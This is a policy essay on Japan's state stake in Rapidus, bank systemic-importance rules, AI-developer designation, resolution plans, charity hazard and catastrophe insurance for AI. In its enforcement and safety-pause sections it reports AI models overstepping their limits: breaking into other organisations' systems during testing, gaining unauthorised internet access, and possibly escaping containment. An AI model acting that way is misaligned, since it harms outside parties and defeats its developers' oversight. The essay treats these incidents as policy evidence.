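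The government limits itself to 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus so that private managers can run the company, but it can convert its other shares into voting ones if the business deteriorates. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* put its maximum share of the votes after conversion at 40% in February, while Tom's Hardware put it at about 60% in July. The June investment probably explains the difference, because it raised the state's contribution to ¥250 billion of about ¥425 billion in capital, or 59%. The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as share transfers, technology partnerships and, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025), the appointment of directors.

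These terms are stronger than Washington's at Intel, where the government must usually vote as the board recommends. With a majority, Japanese officials could replace the managers or sell the company before it spent more money, but they would take control only once Rapidus was in trouble. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reports concern that the state's powers could undermine private management even before a crisis.

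The state also owns the factory through NEDO, a research agency under METI, which leases it to Rapidus. NEDO reviews the company's technical progress before approving each year's research budget. The government plans to exchange buildings and equipment for more shares. Officials who defended the earlier spending will therefore have to decide whether to continue it, as French officials did with Bull.

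Progress was quick at first. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025, using IBM technology, and made its first 2-nanometre transistors that July. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Rapidus's president did not disclose how many chips worked.

The memory on the chip has been harder. An advanced processor needs hundreds of millions of memory cells, called SRAM, and Rapidus needed to make them reliably by summer 2026 to stay on schedule. In November it still could not make working ones, according to people cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported that the company called its research confidential and said it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

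On December 3 Rapidus gave up part of that target. It postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later, though it still plans to start making simpler chips for cars and robots on schedule. 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) reported that the company blamed customers' rising requirements. That is plausible, since AI chips are changing fast, but 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) says that work on the memory cells was also well behind. TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in volume since the summer.

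Rapidus's shortage of customers is more worrying than a delay of a year or so, which need not ruin a new chipmaker. The company was talking to more than 60 potential customers in early 2026, but by July none had promised to buy in volume. The factory will cost about the same to run whether it is full or half empty. If orders do not come, the government could press Japanese companies to place them or buy the chips itself, as French public bodies bought CII's computers.

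Japan has let a chipmaker fail before. In 2009 a state-owned bank put ¥30 billion into Elpida, the country's last big maker of computer memory, and three years later Elpida went bankrupt. The American company Micron bought it and kept making chips in Hiroshima. The government has now given Rapidus about a hundred times what it risked on Elpida, and no minister had promised that Elpida would succeed.

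## Does systemic importance bring heavier or lighter oversight?

A Japanese minister could call Rapidus too important to fail without triggering any special rules. In banking, an official finding that a bank's failure could damage the whole financial system, called a *systemic designation*, has legal consequences. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments began to publish a list of these banks and gave them stricter rules than others.

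Designation as systemically important brought banks heavier rules, but it did not guarantee strict enforcement, and US regulators are now relaxing the rules. Several laws also set extra requirements for powerful AI models or important technology suppliers, but hardly any cover what would happen if an AI developer went bankrupt.

### How regulators designate a bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, publishes an annual list of about 30 global systemically important banks. Regulators score banks on their size, their links to other financial companies, the lack of substitutes for their services, their complexity and their cross-border business. Banks that score high enough go on the list, and a higher score means a larger capital surcharge.

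Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, so it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. The Federal Reserve based the US surcharge on the expected damage from a bank's failure, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the harm it would do. If one bank's failure would do three times as much harm as another's, the first bank should have enough extra capital to make its failure a third as likely. The average US surcharge is 2.7%, according to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks. At that rate, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets would need an extra $27 billion of capital.

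The Federal Reserve also estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and uses the estimates to set part of their capital requirements. The biggest banks must issue long-term debt that regulators can turn into shares if the bank fails, so that bondholders bear losses instead of taxpayers. They must also write resolution plans, or "living wills". In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the largest US banks, and later barred one of them, Wells Fargo, from some kinds of expansion until it improved its plan. The eight largest US banks all passed the most recent review, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

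### Did the bank reforms work?

The FSB (2021) evaluated the reforms and concluded that they had made banks more resilient and easier to wind up, that signs of moral hazard had diminished, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. But few banks had gone through the new procedures, so the FSB relied on indirect evidence, such as what investors seemed to expect. Hellwig (2021) argued in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that too-big-to-fail was "still with us". He thought the FSB had taken too narrow a view of capital in a draft of the evaluation, partly by overlooking that banks with plenty of capital have less need to shrink after losses.

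Two failures in March 2023 provided more direct evidence. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list and had a resolution plan, but Swiss ministers feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis. Instead, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Holders of some Credit Suisse bonds lost 16 billion francs, while shareholders received about 3 billion. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it, so the rescue cost taxpayers little.

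Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of systemically important banks. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size a few years earlier. When it failed, the US government protected all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, because officials feared runs on other banks. A list based mainly on size will miss some companies that governments decide to protect in a crisis.

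### US regulators relax the rules

US regulators began to loosen the rules for the largest banks in 2025:

- In November 2025 they eased the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital.
- In March 2026 they proposed new capital rules and a smaller surcharge, which would average 2.3%.
- In June the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to cut the information in its version of the resolution plans by more than half and to exempt more banks.
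- On September 30 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to seek comments on its models and scenarios every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

The March proposals and the stress test changes would together lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8%, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. On December 1, the Federal Reserve expected to finish the capital and surcharge rules soon, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

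There are good reasons for some of this. The surcharge formula uses fixed amounts, so a bank's surcharge can rise as the economy grows even if the bank is no larger relative to the economy. Aiken and colleagues also point out that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, so they would keep most of the added protection. According to S&P Global, FDIC chairman Travis Hill argues that shorter resolution plans would focus on what officials need to know when a bank fails.

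But less capital would leave the financial system with a smaller buffer against shocks, as Axios' *Wall Street cops propose new slate of easier big bank rules* (2026) noted. Opening the stress tests to comment has another drawback, because banks that know how a test works can rearrange their assets to pass it without becoming safer. AI developers could likewise adjust their models to pass a regulator's tests without making them safer, if they knew exactly how the tests worked.

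### HSBC and the fear of prosecuting a large bank

On November 1, 2012, the FSB put HSBC in the highest tier then in use on its list of systemically important banks, alongside Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase. Less than six weeks later, the US Justice Department gave HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement, as it later did with Boeing. HSBC admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its US business and that it had broken US sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an independent monitor for five years.

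Fears for financial stability were part of the reason. In 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution and that senior officials had overruled them. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned American officials that charges could have serious consequences for the financial system. HSBC might have lost its US banking licence if convicted. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later denied that any bank was too big to jail.

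These fears were probably exaggerated. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and stayed in business, partly because regulators let them keep their licences. Officials might have been able to arrange the same for HSBC. HSBC's importance brought it both stricter capital rules and a more lenient prosecution.

US AI policy has followed nearly the opposite pattern. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, but according to a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents developers from releasing models, using criteria it has not specified.

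### Insurers that escaped designation

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also let a group of US regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), place important financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance business, GE Capital, but none of them is still designated.

GE Capital sold more than half of its assets, and FSOC released it from designation in June 2016. General Electric also had business reasons to shrink it, but designation should work roughly this way, with a company becoming less dangerous to escape the extra rules.

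MetLife went to court instead. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation because FSOC had not assessed how likely the company was to fall into financial distress and had ignored what designation would cost it. The Trump administration later dropped the government's appeal. FSOC released AIG in 2017, nine years after the government rescued it, and Prudential, the last designated company, in October 2018.

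FSOC then stopped selecting companies for its designations committee to consider. It gave this as the reason the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by federal inspectors general. The inspectors called the lack of meetings a matter of concern because the committee's charter required it to meet every quarter. But they found no fault with FSOC's efforts to carry out its legal duties, since other committees were monitoring risks, and they suggested changing the charter.

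In March 2026, FSOC proposed to look first at risky activities instead of individual companies, and to add steps before it could designate a company as systemically important, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The U.S. Treasury said the proposal underscored the importance of economic growth and security, which are also common reasons for regulating AI developers lightly. FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic in any case, because this power covers only companies mainly in finance.

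### What AI and technology rules cover

Rules for AI developers and technology suppliers use several different tests of importance.

| Rules | Who they apply to | Main duties | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or that the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | Formal requests for information and an inquiry into two developers |
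| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million of annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | No known penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
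| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology suppliers that EU financial companies depend on | Manage the risk of outages and cyberattacks, and accept inspections | Regulators have designated 19 suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability | Follow six basic rules, test their resilience and report incidents | Regulators have overseen four suppliers since July 2026 |

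The EU AI Act is the most demanding of these for AI developers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold this way. Its criteria include how many people or businesses use the model, but not how much debt the developer has.

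The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice". But it began to use its formal powers within weeks, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In September a spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern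 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's duties apply to developers that put models on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be on the market yet. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

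The Commission may also lack the staff for many such inquiries. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model.

Even so, the Commission opened an inquiry into two of the world's most important developers less than three months after it got its powers. Both are American, so an inquiry into Mistral would better test whether Europe treats its own developers the same way.

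California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI denied this, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is largely true of the state laws, which let developers write most of their own standards, but the EU Act does require developers to reduce systemic risks. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the state laws into a national standard (Khan, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI does not find the state laws very burdensome, although it would also benefit from one set of rules.

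The financial rules come closer to the idea of "too important to fail", because regulators choose suppliers by how much banks and insurers depend on them. The first four companies the UK Treasury designated belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* warns that trouble at one supplier could disrupt many financial firms at once. The EU designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, which also include large cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators could add AI developers if banks came to rely on them directly.

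None of these rules limits how much a developer can borrow or requires it to hold capital against losses. Most address dangerous models or interruptions to a service. The UK rules go slightly further by requiring a designated supplier to prepare to end a service in an orderly way and, where relevant, transfer it to another company. But they cover only services to financial companies, and do not determine who would take charge of a failed developer's models.

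### What a resolution plan for an AI developer would need

No government appears to require AI developers to write resolution plans, and detailed proposals are hard to find. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) makes a related argument for regulating a developer as a whole, not only its models. Rules could then cover how the developer protects secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. A bankruptcy would strain both protections.

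The most urgent task would be to guard the model weights. A bankruptcy court usually tries to get a good price for creditors, and the highest bidder might have poor security or links to a hostile government. The US government can block foreign purchases on national security grounds. When the American battery maker A123 went bankrupt in 2012, a Chinese company bought most of it, but an American company took over its government contracts. A resolution plan could set security conditions for buyers in advance and list unreleased models that the developer would delete instead of selling. It could also place an encrypted copy of important weights with a custodian, though every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

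Essential users would need the service to continue until they could switch. The plan would have to identify them, perhaps including a hospital that uses a model to read scans but not a company that uses one to write advertisements. It would also have to specify who would pay. If essential users needed 5% of the capacity that costs Anthropic $9.9 billion a quarter, which is only an assumption, six months of computing for them would cost about $1 billion. A rich developer could set that much aside in advance, and the government would not have to rescue the whole company to keep the service running.

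Somebody would also have to detect misuse, fix security flaws and respond if a model behaved dangerously. The employees who do this work could find other jobs within days. A plan could reserve money to retain them and set a minimum number of safety staff, below which the company must restrict a model or switch it off. Bank plans are meant to keep essential services running, but an AI plan would also have to include criteria for when stopping the service was safer.

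Computing contracts would be awkward to transfer. US bankruptcy law generally prevents suppliers from cancelling a contract just because the customer is bankrupt, and often lets the customer transfer it to a buyer. But the customer must usually either give up the contract or keep all of it and make up any missed payments. A developer that needed only 5% of the capacity under a $100 billion contract could not keep just that part. To keep only what it needed, it would have to put essential services in a separate contract beforehand. Regulators dealt with a similar problem at banks by making them rewrite financial contracts so that trading partners could not all cancel as soon as a bank failed.

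Credit Suisse's experience suggests a written plan is not enough. Developers could rehearse by moving essential users to a rival's model for a day, which would show whether the replacement worked and whether the rival had spare capacity. A rehearsal would be less informative about a crash in which the rival was failing too.

### Would designation look like a promise of rescue?

Lenders might treat an official list of AI developers that are too important to fail as a list of the ones the government would save. House Republicans objected to the US designations of banks and insurers on these grounds for years. The evidence is mostly against this objection. The FSB found that signs of moral hazard at large banks diminished after the post-crisis reforms, although designation was only one of those reforms. MetLife also sued to end its designation, which suggests it expected to lose more from extra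 rules than it gained from cheaper borrowing.

That argument works only if designation is burdensome. Google Cloud and the London Stock Exchange Group publicly welcomed their designations under DORA, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. They may just have been polite, but DORA does not make them raise more capital, and customers may take official oversight as a mark of quality. If designation required an AI developer to set aside money and prepare for its own failure, lenders would have less reason to expect a rescue. If it required only reports and meetings with officials, the developer could appear to have government backing with little added burden.

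Designation could also give large developers an advantage over smaller ones, if customers preferred a supplier that the government had called essential. A government could avoid naming companies by attaching the duties to a service. For example, any company supplying AI to run a power grid might need a tested replacement and enough money for an orderly shutdown. Small suppliers would find these duties expensive, and some might leave the market. As with FSOC's approach to risky activities, officials could also study a service for years without imposing duties on anyone.

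## Expected state protection and AI developers' safety decisions

In theory, an AI developer that expects the state to help it after an accident may spend less on preventing one, even if it has no debts. This is called charity hazard. The extra risk falls on the accident's victims, whereas the extra risk from moral hazard over debt falls mainly on whoever repays the lenders. No public evidence shows that charity hazard influenced the main safety decisions of 2026, which competition and the developers' own accidents explain better.

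### How the state can help without a bailout

A government's promise to refuse disaster relief is as hard to believe as a promise of no bailouts, so people expect protection, and governments often fail to charge for it in advance. The expectation of relief can lead people to underinsure, a problem known as charity hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers. A disaster must be large enough to force the government to respond, and officials must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that they would prop it up afterwards. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out risks such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure, and thinks the second is becoming more likely.

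The government could help by sending emergency teams to contain the damage, paying relief to victims, or giving the developer favourable loans and contracts so that it recovers faster. The second condition matters mainly for the loans and contracts, because governments send emergency teams and relief money after a disaster whether or not they need the company that caused it.

Whether relief makes a developer less careful depends on who pays for it in the end. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the developer can afford to pay. If the government covers $40 billion and never recovers it, the developer pays only $60 billion, so preventing the accident is worth 40% less to it. If the government recovers the $40 billion, the relief doesn't change the developer's incentives. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible had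 received little relief that they didn't have to repay, although they relied on the government's emergency services. Recovering the money might be harder after an AI accident, because investigators would have to prove whose model caused it.

### A safety measure that the owners might not buy

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm to the public and destroy the developer, which is worth $500 billion to its owners. On average, the measure saves the public $10 billion and the owners $5 billion, so the owners buy it.

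Now suppose the owners believe there is a 70% chance that the state would protect them. They would expect to lose their $500 billion in only 30% of disasters, so the measure is worth $1.5 billion to them and they do not buy it.

| Believed chance of protection | What the measure is worth to the owners | Do they pay $2 billion for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 30% | $3.5 billion | Yes |
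| 60% | $2 billion | It makes no difference to them |
| 70% | $1.5 billion | No |
| 90% | $0.5 billion | No |

In this example, protection lets the owners keep everything, which is more generous than most rescues, including Tepco's. If a rescue repaid the lenders but left the owners with nothing, the owners would still lose $500 billion in a disaster, so they would still buy the measure. Wiping out shareholders therefore does more to encourage owners to prevent accidents than to limit debt, because they have already gained from cheap borrowing.

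Owners may turn down worthwhile measures even when they expect no rescue. If the measure cost $7 billion, the public would gain $10 billion from it, but the owners would gain only $5 billion. The developer could not pay for the other $500 billion of harm, so its owners can ignore that part. This makes the developer partly judgment-proof. If the owners had to pay for all the harm, they would spend up to $10 billion on the measure. Being judgment-proof lowers that to $5 billion, and a 70% chance of protection lowers it further, to $1.5 billion.

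There is good evidence that this happens in other industries. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas made oil and gas companies post bonds against environmental damage, some companies with poor environmental records left the industry, and well blowouts and water pollution fell.

Leading AI developers are much richer than small drilling companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks whether they could pay a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet could easily have paid it, but Anthropic probably could not have. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments, so it is no longer judgment-proof for an accident of that size. A $1 trillion claim would still ruin it.

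### What did Altman mean by "insurer of last resort"?

The podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) in October 2025 and released it in November, on the day Sarah Friar suggested a federal backstop. In the interview, the economist Tyler Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort" for anything large enough, as financial crises had shown. He expected this to apply to AI because of its likely effect on the economy, but did not want officials writing OpenAI's insurance policies.

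Gizmodo and PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* linked the remark to bailouts of failing companies. The next day, Altman said that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he accepted a last-resort role for the state only in a catastrophe, such as a national-scale cyberattack using AI.

The transcript partly supports both readings. Cowen had asked about insurance against accidents, which fits Altman's clarification. But Altman mentioned financial crises in which governments rescued companies that could not pay their debts. He may not have separated the two ideas when he spoke.

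Even by Altman's account, he expected the state to bear some of the cost of an AI catastrophe. That expectation would give OpenAI less reason to be careful only if the company thought it would not have to pay for the protection, in advance or afterwards. The remark is not evidence that OpenAI skipped any safety measure.

### The safety commitments and pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. On February 24, 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that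 the risk of catastrophe is significant.

These reasons are about competition, but they don't rule out that the company also expected a rescue, since no company would announce that it was taking less care for that reason. The timing is better evidence. Pete Hegseth threatened to shut Anthropic out of government work on the same day, so it had less reason than most companies to count on the administration's help.

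OpenAI's two pauses came after it admitted in July, as Common Dreams reported, that during internal testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI later said it had resumed frontier training without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

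OpenAI reportedly offered the government a stake in July, so it had better reason than Anthropic to expect government support. Yet OpenAI paused while Anthropic gave up its commitment, which is the opposite of what charity hazard would predict. However, two companies are far too few to test the theory, and OpenAI was reacting to its own failures.

Anthropic has also since put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January because of safety and security concerns, Lotz reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, according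 to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If the law required every developer to pause, a developer would not fall behind its American rivals by waiting.

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and a chance to write their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. If these critics are right, the pauses are weaker evidence of how careful the companies are. But a developer that felt sure of the state's protection would have less need to win over the public or influence future rules.

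Better evidence of charity hazard would be an internal document in which managers rejected a safety measure because they expected government help. Another sign would be a developer cutting its safety spending relative to its rivals after the government became more dependent on it. Neither seems to have been found.

The evidence that competition reduces care is stronger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. Trout doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to pay for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it is plausible for companies that think the winner of the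 race will shape the future.

Competition and expected protection can also reinforce each other. Suppose the safety measure delays a release, and the loss of customers to rivals raises its total cost from $2 billion to $4 billion. The owners would then be indifferent between adopting the measure and skipping it at a 20% chance of protection, instead of 60%. Expected protection might therefore matter in a close race even if managers hardly thought about it.

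### Could a disaster bring a crackdown instead?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. Federal regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. The accident contributed to this, but orders for reactors had already been falling for several years.

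A developer that fears a crackdown has a strong reason to prevent accidents. Trout argues that anyone who expects a regulatory backlash should expect less charity hazard, since the two are to some extent mutually exclusive. But a state rescue and a backlash can happen together, as when Tepco was rescued and also got a much stricter regulator. Still, the prospect of a crackdown makes protection less valuable to the owners, because a rescued developer is worth little if it cannot sell its models.

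A crackdown would also hurt rivals. If it cost two of them $200 billion each, the safety measure would be worth another $4 billion to them, but the developer deciding whether to buy it would have no financial reason to count that benefit. Each company therefore has an incentive to save money on safety and let the others pay to be careful.

After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies realised they were "hostages of each other" and tried to solve this problem by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. It once helped force out a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the institute unusually effective but thinks it depended on the threat of stricter government rules.

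A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners then pressed them to settle. AI developers that police one another might similarly prefer to keep an embarrassing test result private.

The US government's response to dangerous AI has been uneven so far. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic's newest models off the market before they caused a disaster. In July, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the Hugging Face break-in would finally bring safety regulation, but no federal law followed. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September, as more people called for regulation, President Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic. A developer could reasonably conclude that a minor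 accident would bring few new rules. An accident that killed many people would be much more likely to bring a crackdown.

### How the nuclear industry shares its liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits US nuclear companies' liability for accidents and, in return, requires them to carry insurance. Each plant must have about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to help any victims still uncompensated.

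This arrangement gives victims much more than one small company could pay. Insurers also keep staff ready to handle claims, which leaves the government with less emergency work. But the cap would leave most of the cost of a large disaster uncovered. Compensation for Fukushima has already reached roughly $68 billion, about four times what the American system would provide.

The act also does little to reward care, because riskier plants pay essentially the same rates as safer ones. Since 1975, plant owners have had to contribute to the shared layer, but only after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that owners began policing one another effectively only after they had experienced Three Mile Island and begun paying premiums in advance.

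A shared fund for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $20 billion, they could pay $100 billion, a tenth of the harm in the $1 trillion disaster. Each would have a strong reason to watch the others, since a rival's accident could cost it $20 billion. But if the developers paid only after a disaster, they might owe the money just when a crackdown or a market crash had left them less able to pay. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this.

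### Would compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Trout proposes requiring large AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Trout would prefer the insurer to be a mutual, a company owned by its customers, and would not let developers meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, and such companies could gain business from the requirement. According to the paper, the start-up did not fund the research.

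If insurance isn't mandatory, the developers that most need it might not buy it. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, because optimists build faster. They would also have little reason to insure against claims they could never pay.

The premium alone would probably have little effect on the owners' decision. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million when the chance of a disaster is 2% and $200 million when it is 1%. The safety measure would therefore save the owners another $200 million in premiums. With a 70% chance of state protection, this would raise the measure's value to them from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, still less than the $2 billion it costs.

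An insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that did not adopt the measure. An ordinary insurer would gain only $200 million on average from insisting, and might lose the customer to a less demanding competitor. Developers who jointly owned a mutual insurer would have more reason to insist, because the measure would also save the two rivals $4 billion by making a crackdown less likely. This is a good argument for a mutual, but a mutual would also give developers power over a competitor's release dates, so the government would have to make sure they used that power only for safety.

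Critics doubt that insurers make good regulators. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers reduced companies' legal liability by bringing in lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which could make further harm more likely. An AI insurer might similarly prefer that a developer not write down the results of a worrying test. Trout's answer is to make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent, which would reduce the benefit of hiding evidence of negligence.

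AI risk is also hard to price because insurers usually rely on records of past accidents, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Trout accepts that insurers struggle with risks nobody has thought of but doubts that any other institution does better. The nuclear industry's record with insurance is mixed. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance when the accident happened, although nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without such insurance.

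Insurance also cannot cover most of a $1 trillion disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes that the government cover the largest risks and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on the risk it poses. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks. To encourage honest answers, the scheme would reward experts whose answers were more common than the group had predicted.

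A fee like this could change the decision in the example. If it equalled the expected harm beyond the $500 billion the developer could pay, it would be $10 billion at a 2% risk and $5 billion at 1%. By cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, the safety measure would save the owners $5 billion in fees, so they would buy it even if they were certain of protection. But the scheme depends on accurate risk estimates. If the experts put the risk at a twentieth of its true level, the saving would be only $250 million, and owners who put the chance of protection at 70% would again refuse.

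Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the government shares insurers' losses after a large attack. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. Regulators could copy this annual exercise for AI without promising to cover any losses, and ask both developers and insurers what an accident would cost and who would pay. The programme is a poor model for pricing, however, because it charges only after an attack and at essentially flat rates.
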